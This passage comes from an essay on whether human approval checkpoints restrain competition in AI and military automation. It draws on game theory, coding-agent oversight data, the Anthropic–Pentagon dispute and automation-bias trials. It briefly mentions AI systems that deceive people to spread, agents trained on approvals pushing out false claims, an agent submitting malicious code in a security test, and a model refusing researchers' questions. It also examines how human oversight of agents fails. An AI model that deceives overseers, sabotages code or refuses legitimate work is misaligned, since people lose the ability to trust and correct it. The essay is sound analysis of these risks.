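Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automated system handed control back to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring it. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

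In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief said early on that Uber would likely not be at fault, but that charges against the safety driver were possible. Elish argues that attention in such cases moves to the operators and away from the people who designed the system and gave them an almost impossible job. She doesn't claim that operators do nothing wrong, and this driver may have been looking away from the road.

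If this happens often, a human checkpoint could make a race worse. A company that can pass the blame to an employee has less to lose from an accident, so it can take more risks. It might even keep the checkpoint for that purpose.

The pilots and the safety driver had to step in when something went wrong, whereas a person at a checkpoint in the strict sense approves each action beforehand. But the same could happen at a checkpoint. Elish describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla that the driver approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. The car would wait for the driver, who would then share responsibility for a manoeuvre the software had chosen.

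Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. Patients sued the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

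Blame can reach the people with control, especially if an investigation comes before press coverage. This suggests holding a named person responsible who is senior enough to decide how fast the system runs and whether the checkpoint stays, while also keeping the company liable. Elish studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and none of her cases shows whether the threat of blame would slow a race.

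### Shared stakes

A nuclear war or an AI system that nobody can control would harm people on both sides of a race. Someone at a checkpoint might therefore refuse a move that improves their side's chances of winning but makes a catastrophe more likely. This argument holds only if the catastrophe would reach them, they know it could happen, and they would rather lose the race than risk it.

This may not be enough. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take risks even though a disaster would be equally bad for all of them. If thinking about their shared danger reduced the teams' enmity from 0.5 to 0.1, a leader who is 0.05 ahead could raise its safety level from 0.1 to 0.5, but half of such races would still end in disaster.

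Automation can also make the risks of war less equal. Shovelain and McKernon observe that military robots protect a country's own personnel, and that war coverage often focuses on domestic casualties, so the public may pay less attention to a war fought by machines. A person on another continent who approves a strike is in little danger from it unless the conflict spreads.

Instead of relying on a human checkpoint, designers could program a machine to put avoiding catastrophe above almost everything else, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened or angry person. But a rival would have to trust a program it probably can't inspect. The rival can more easily believe that the people on the other side want to live, and in a stag hunt that belief may be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The belief won't help much if one side thinks the catastrophe is likely and the other thinks it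 is a fantasy, because the side that dismisses the danger will see no reason to stop.

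## Will competitors remove the human to gain speed?

A human checkpoint can restrain a race only while the competitors keep it, and the race gives them a reason to remove it. A competitor that waits for a person loses time or output, and the loss hurts most when a rival has stopped waiting. The strength of this reason depends on who suffers from the removal and on what happens to the first competitor to remove the checkpoint.

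### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep a checkpoint or remove it. The table gives their payoffs in invented units, with A's payoff first.

| | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A removes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firms are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two brokers. If A removes its checkpoint, it gets 4 instead of 3 when B keeps its own, and 1 instead of 0 when B doesn't. The same is true of B, so both remove their checkpoints and get 1, although they would each have had 3 by keeping them.

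Now suppose that removing a checkpoint mostly endangers the firm that does it. A bank that stops checking large transfers, for example, may lose its own money. If accidents cut the lone remover's payoff from 4 to 2, a firm no longer gains by removing its checkpoint when its rival keeps one, though it still gains when its rival doesn't. The game is now a stag hunt, and it is stable for both firms to keep their checkpoints. If A thinks that B will keep its checkpoint with probability *p*, keeping is worth 3*p* to A and removing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). A therefore does better to keep its checkpoint if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

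A race becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma as more of the damage falls on other people. A company whose AI system caused a catastrophe would bear only part of the harm, so the races that most worry writers on AI may resemble that game.

A penalty can change the incentives in the first game. Suppose a regulator fines a firm 4 units if it discovers that the firm has removed its checkpoint, and the chance of discovery is *d*. If B keeps its checkpoint, A expects 4 − 4*d* from removing its own and 3 from keeping it. If B has removed its checkpoint, A expects 1 − 4*d* from removal and 0 from keeping. In both cases, A does better to keep its checkpoint once *d* is above 25%, and the same is true for B. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 50% for a fine of 2 to work, and 10% for a fine of 10. A fine below 1 would not work even if discovery were certain.

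The threat of retaliation can also deter firms from removing their checkpoints, without a regulator. Suppose the firms play the first game repeatedly, and B will permanently remove its checkpoint once it sees that A has removed its own. If A removes its checkpoint, it gains 1 unit in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. A does better to keep its checkpoint if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. If B needs two rounds to notice, that chance must be at least 58%.

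Both remedies require somebody to notice that the human has been removed, and a firm can save most of the time human review takes without dismissing anyone. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that when approving a polished draft is easier than checking the records behind it, real control moves to whoever prepares the draft, while the person at the end keeps the right to sign. In one of Niu's examples, the emperors of Tang dynasty China wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could after a rebellion, so they used court eunuchs as messengers. The emperor kept the final say, but the eunuchs gradually came to set his agenda by deciding which reports reached him first.

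### The evolutionary argument

The two firms in the matrix choose to remove their checkpoints. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that the result could be the same even if most competitors never made that choice.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there must be variation, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that customers don't want. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to capable AI systems will tend to outperform those that don't, so systems that work without people will spread. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that look after their own interests, for example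 by deceiving people, over systems that put people first.

Firms without human checkpoints can come to hold most of a market even if no firm changes its policy, as long as they grow faster. For example, if they start with 10% of the market and grow by 20% a year while the rest grow by 5%, they will have about 30% after ten years and 62% after twenty.

The argument depends on removal still being profitable after accidents, fines and lost customers. In the stag hunt version of the matrix, firms that keep their checkpoints do better on average when more than half of their competitors also keep them, so selection would then eliminate the firms that remove them. Buyers and governments also help decide which practices spread, much as breeders decide which traits spread in dogs. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable either, and proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, constraining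 what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

Another reply is that people can keep up if they have better tools. In "Cyborgism", a 2023 LessWrong post, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous Janus propose that AI safety researchers use language models to extend their own thinking instead of handing the work to autonomous agents. The model produces many possible continuations of an idea, and the person sets the goals and chooses which continuations to pursue. If a person with such tools does better work than the software alone, removing the person puts a competitor at a disadvantage.

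The post is about research, though, and it warns that the same methods could speed up the development of dangerous AI. The reply may also work only for a time, because as software improves, a person has less to add but still needs as long to read and think. In Schulman's scenario, where AI systems outperform people at basically all jobs, people would have very little to add. An augmented worker also isn't necessarily a checkpoint, since someone who produces twice as much with AI gives somebody else twice as much to check.

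### What users of coding agents do

Software development is a good place to look for evidence because programmers were among the first to use AI agents on a large scale and their tools keep detailed records. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off and let it approve its own actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran the agent on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

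Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise the agent, not losing interest in supervising it. That is plausible, but it still means people move from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and can intervene.

The figures don't show how much experience itself changes people. Those who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. The data also included nothing about rivals. If many people give up manual approval merely to save themselves trouble, even mild competitive pressure may be enough to remove the human checkpoint.

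Anthropic also used Claude to classify about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step is less practical when there are more steps. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, so a customer could in principle keep a checkpoint for those and lose little speed. These figures depend on Claude's classifications of single actions, and they don't include any review that customers carried out later.

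Some people think the approvals were of little use anyway. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a figure that people approve 93% of the permissions that agents request. In the earlier example of three checkpoints, most military exchanges ran to the end at a similar approval rate, 95%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests may be harmless. But the programmer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not make them behave safely. He prefers an automatic mode that tries to block harmful actions, though by the figures he discusses it would still have missed 11% of them.

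If Willison is right, removing the person can make a single agent safer. But it would also remove someone who could refuse to continue, so a firm could reduce its own errors while weakening whatever restraint its staff exercised over a race.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. If a colleague must approve the change, the review is a human checkpoint.

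*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output roughly doubled, but review also changed.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
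|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that had no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase, even though people were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before.

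Much of the additional reviewing was also superficial. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Towards the end of the period, the company began letting some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This could mean much of the human review was unnecessary. But these measures don't capture outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and some faults take years to appear.

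This happened without the company deciding to abolish human review. It set a target for output but none for scrutiny, and the number of reviewers didn't keep up. A rival's pace could act as such a target, but He and colleagues studied one firm and don't report what its competitors did. They also warn that the firm was unusually favourable to AI, so other firms may change less. AI doesn't account for the whole doubling either, and their more cautious estimate is that it raised a developer's output by about 46%.

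Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI involvement, and this rate hardly changed over time. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI involvement, but the gap vanished when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

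*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Projects also approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than from core members.

Companies can also add checkpoints. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). The stag hunt version of the matrix predicts this, because Amazon suffers when its own software fails.

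### A supplier that insisted on human control

Human checkpoints may slow decisions much more in war, where automation can shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models in weapons that no person controls.

The department already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following timeline from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

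Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, ruled out using Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current AI systems aren't reliable enough and that proper safeguards don't exist yet. So Anthropic was insisting on human control only for the time being. It also doesn't keep every restraint in all circumstances, since it had withdrawn a pledge to pause its own development that same week.

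OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the day after Anthropic's refusal. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The condition is only as strict as those rules, and the department's directive allows some weapons to select and engage targets without further input from an operator.

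OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons under its Pentagon agreement, because it provides them only through the cloud and such weapons would need a model on board. It also keeps its own safety filters in place and its staff involved, and argues that today's rules will still apply under the contract even if the government later relaxes them. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes that critics doubt the limits will hold. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed any punishment of Anthropic.

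The department punished Anthropic anyway. In March, it declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the decision didn't affect their other uses of Claude.

Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority saw the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusing a contract term rather than to its advocacy, and held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent.

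The department had its own safety argument, that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found this concern reasonable. The evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems.

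Here a customer penalised a firm for insisting on a checkpoint, whereas the regulator in the matrix fines firms for removing one. A penalty like the customer's can give firms a reason to remove their checkpoints even in a stag hunt, where each would otherwise do best to keep its own if the other did. If a buyer withdraws more than 1 unit of business from every firm that keeps its checkpoint, two firms that both keep theirs get less than 2 each, and either would gain by removing its own.

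Anthropic could afford the penalty. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, cites the company's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but puts the proceeds of its stock market listing in November at $81.3 billion. A company that depended on military contracts would have found refusing much harder. The refusal also did little to limit what the department could do, since another supplier had agreed to terms within a day. It may have helped make human control an issue in OpenAI's contract, but OpenAI presents the limits in that contract as its own.

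A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department has now stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 20 November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In the remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two exceptions Amodei had described.

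On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. If the full court adopts that view, the department could still buy from someone else but would find it harder to make its contractors do the same.

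## Do people at a checkpoint decide, or do they approve what the machine proposes?

A competitor can keep its human checkpoint and still lose the benefit if the person there approves whatever the machine proposes. The reviewer may be able to judge a proposal but accept it because it comes from the machine (automation bias), may no longer know enough to judge it (skill loss), or may be capable and independent but have too many proposals to look at (overload). Each failure needs its own remedy. More time, for example, would help an overloaded reviewer but would do little for one who has forgotten how to do the work.

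### Automation bias, skill loss and overload

These worries predate today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers traditionally let the machine run the process and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then faces the hardest cases with the least practice, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents. They think it becomes harder for a person to step in reliably as a system becomes more capable.

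Governments have nevertheless made human oversight central to their rules on algorithms. Green (2021) surveyed 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He objected that they rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests people can't. He also argued that the policies help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm, much as Elish's moral crumple zone does. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works. They could adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval.

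Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare a diagnosis with a known answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The researchers gave them a suggested rating for each mammogram from a simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was a real new product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

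Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Training may not prevent this either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases and were free to reject them. One group's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received error-free suggestions, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the whole loss came from those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 23 percentage points. Both groups had AI suggestions, so the trial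 doesn't show how well the physicians would have done alone.

The evidence on skill loss is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, and one in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. But brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence about the ability to spot a faulty proposal. Newcomers may be a bigger concern, because they might never develop the judgement that today's reviewers gained by doing the work themselves. People don't necessarily learn from a machine's mistakes either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

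Even reviewers who have kept their skill and independence can fail when they have too much to review. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. AI agents make this worse because they produce so much. Inc. Russia, summarising Anthropic's study of its own staff, reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's agents were working about six hours for every hour that people worked. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced that day. Yet the agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply, so Anthropic also had a strong reason to ask people for fewer decisions.

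One way to reduce the number of approvals is to have people approve whole plans instead of single actions. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, and its coding agent has a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan beforehand. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step.

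The failures can also reinforce one another. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could arise when developers train agents on people's approvals. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training then makes such summaries more common, and the next reviewer has less reason to look closely. This loop is a conjecture, but El and Zou found something similar. When they trained models to win an audience's approval, false claims usually increased.

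### Fifty analysts and a hidden preference

Unlike most diagnoses, a company's decision to launch a product or a state's decision to respond to a rival can't be checked against a correct answer. The most relevant evidence on such decisions is a randomised trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which ran the trial and develops the agent used in it.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advice programme at a fictional farm cooperative. The analysts specialised in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. Working with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, they had to estimate how much the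 programme raised productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

Each analyst had to make four decisions: how to measure productivity, which method of comparison to use, whether to estimate the effect for all farms or only those in the programme, and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour, and another set its preference on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

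On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% did when the agent favoured the alternative, an effect of 72 percentage points. The rate ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

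According to Mediafax's Romanian report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them. Some of the analysts' agreement with the agent could still have come from those who had no view of their own and heard a reasonable argument.

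The agent had less apparent influence on the final recommendation. Among analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of the others. In the main analysis, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, describes the test as one-tailed, meaning it checked for an effect in only one direction and was less strict than a two-tailed test.

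By that stage, the analysts could compare their estimate with a threshold for how much the programme had to raise productivity, but the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's preferences on those decisions to predict whether analysts would recommend expanding or ending the programme. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

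An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's final advice and still reach a conclusion that its earlier advice had largely determined. A human checkpoint that covers only the last decision would not catch that earlier influence. Niu's eunuchs had similar influence when they chose which reports reached the emperor first.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as those who credited it with the leading role. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. A company that asks its reviewers for written reasons could therefore collect good ones without learning how much the machine had influenced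 the decision.

The trial doesn't show that the analysts did poor work, because both options were defensible. TecnoAndroid reasonably objects that people can follow a sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. The researchers can't tell whether the analysts were convinced or simply went along. No group worked with a human adviser, so the trial also can't show whether people defer more to an agent than to a persuasive colleague.

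The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, which may be weaker in ordinary work. They tested one task, one profession and one model. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its agent, although the main finding is not good publicity for the company. An independent replication would still be valuable.

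Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious methodological errors, and their median time was 90 minutes. Of the 50 who used the agent, three made such errors, and the median time was 65 minutes. The analysts who worked without AI had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. But a reviewer who ignores the machine may also do worse.

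### Doctors with a failing classifier

A person who has relied on a machine for some time also needs to notice when it malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. They gave 48 physicians an AI system for classifying heart sounds and made it malfunction more and more.

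The physicians' diagnostic performance declined as the AI became less reliable, even when humans performed better than the AI and the physicians had good reason to rely on themselves. Their confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Some may have doubted their own judgement before they doubted the machine, which is a serious problem for someone whose job is to detect a malfunction.

In the study by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians' performance fell even when they had to make an initial classification. Asking people to form their own judgement first is a popular remedy for automation bias, because a person who has already given an answer should find it easier to notice a disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, and the researchers who ran Anthropic's trial suggest something similar. It might still reduce the harm in other settings, but the analysts abandoned a stated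 preference in 60% of cases, which is another reason to doubt that it is enough.

People do sometimes reject what a machine proposes. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer (the person who decides which changes a software project accepts) rejected malicious code from an AI agent, though the Institute cautioned against relying on such vigilance. In Anthropic's trial, analysts kept their stated preference in 40% of the cases where the agent argued against it.

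Malicious code may be easier to refuse than a bad move in a race, because there is little to debate once a maintainer sees what the code does. A proposal to launch early or respond to a rival may have sensible reasons behind it and no obvious fault, more like the choices in Anthropic's trial, so someone who is good at catching sabotage could still accept it.

### Two rivals that consult the same model

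Deference to a shared model can make competitors more likely to make the same mistake together, even if it doesn't make any one reviewer worse. Suppose two rivals each have a reviewer who approves a bad proposal half the time. If the reviewers judge independently, both approve in 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5). If they always defer to the same model, and it recommends the bad proposal half the time, both approve in 50%. Each firm's approval rate is 50% either way, so testing one reviewer at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

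Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. If each follows the model 86% of the time, as the analysts did, both approve the bad proposal in 74% of cases when the model recommends it (0.86²) and in 2% when the model recommends against it (0.14²), an average of 38%. These figures are only illustrative, because the 86% rate comes from choices between two defensible options.

| How the reviewers decide | Both approve | Only one approves | Neither approves |
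|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Each follows the same model 86% of the time | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Both always follow the same model | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Whether shared deference makes a race more dangerous depends on how many approvals it takes to cause the harm. In the earlier exchange between two states, escalation continued only if people on both sides approved, so shared deference would raise the risk at two successive checkpoints from 25% to 50%. But if one reckless launch is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one reviewer approves falls from 75% to 50%, because shared deference also makes the rivals more likely to refuse together.

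The difference grows with the number of reviewers. If ten reviewers each approve a bad proposal half the time and judge independently, all ten approve it about once in a thousand cases, compared with half the time if they all follow the same model. A model that favours bad proposals more than half the time would mislead all its users at once, while a more cautious one could restrain them all. Mediafax reports that the researchers in Anthropic's trial have a related concern, that several teams may seem to confirm one another's conclusions when they have used models with the same preferences.

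### What makes refusal real

A person at a checkpoint needs authority to stop the process, time to examine the proposal, independent information, a manageable number of cases and freedom to refuse without penalty. Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to support most of these conditions but don't test them. Existing trials cover only some of the conditions.

The authority to reject a machine's advice isn't enough to ensure that people decide for themselves. Anthropic's analysts and the physicians in Pakistan had that authority, and bad or arbitrary advice still influenced them. But neither trial compared them with people who lacked that authority, so we can't tell how much it helped.

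The benefit of independent information has been only partly tested. The physicians who made an initial classification formed their own opinion, but they based it on the same heart sounds as the AI. A different examination of the patient would provide more independent information, as a second radar would for an officer who receives a missile alarm. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summary against the raw record of its actions, so that the reviewer doesn't depend entirely on the agent's own account.

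None of these trials tested whether people refuse more often when they have more time or fewer cases. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, grouping related actions into one review and leaving routine checks to software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would reserve individual approval for high-value decisions and those that affect vulnerable people, because approving everything becomes rubber-stamping as the volume grows. The software company that doubled its output shows how review can become less thorough when the workload grows faster than the number of reviewers, but its experience wasn't a controlled test of a smaller caseload.

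Mitchell and colleagues would remove the penalty for refusing by choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval and dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny. These trials don't show how much such a penalty matters, because nobody in them lost pay or a job for saying no. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro that offer some evidence on rewards. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions made them much less likely to say so, cut their accuracy to about a third of its level without AI and nearly doubled their confidence. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

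That result also weakens the argument that fear of blame will make a person at a checkpoint careful. People can have a strong reason to get a decision right and still not realise that they should doubt the machine.

An employer can measure how well its reviewers resist bad proposals by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that any metric can become less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Most of these measures take money or time, so a firm under pressure from a rival may well keep the checkpoint but leave out whatever would make reviewers likely to refuse a proposal.

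## Do groups cooperate more when people choose each move or when machines act for them?

Researchers have used games with cash prizes to test versions of the idea that groups do better when people choose each move themselves than when machines act for them. Several of the results go against this idea, which should hold if human decisions restrain competition.

### Six players and a shared disaster

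In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a game that resembles climate policy. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps the money they haven't paid in. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that all six lose everything they have left.

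A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep only 4 (10% of 40). A player whose five partners each pay 20 does best to pay 20 too, because paying nothing would leave the pool at 100 and reduce the player's expected payoff to 4. The game is therefore close to a stag hunt. But within any group, those who pay less keep more, so each player would prefer that someone else make up a shortfall.

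The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, people chose their own payment every round. In the second, each person picked one of five simple programs before the game and could then only watch it play. Three of these programs paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 every round, one paid only when the others had paid little in the previous round, and one paid only when they had paid a lot. In the third, participants configured the program themselves by setting its first payment, a threshold, and what to pay when the others' total in the previous round was above, at or below that threshold. In the fourth, three people played with three programs that participants in earlier successful groups had configured.

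| Who chose the payments | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People, round by round | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Programs that people picked | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Programs that people configured | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The apparent advantage of the programs could easily be luck. If the programs made no difference, the probability of a split at least as unlikely as 8 of 12 against 13 of 15 would be 36% (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Combining the picked and configured programs gives 20 of 23, which lowers the probability only to 20%. The groups of people also came from a separate, earlier experiment. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), COVID-19 prevented the team from running more sessions with configured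 programs and mixed groups.

So the experiment doesn't show that programs help, but it also doesn't support the idea that groups do better when people decide every move. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program can act as a commitment device. People who play round by round often start by paying 2 and then cut back, perhaps because they feel betrayed or hope that others will pay. A person who has handed the game to a program can't cut back partway through. This explanation fits the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own.

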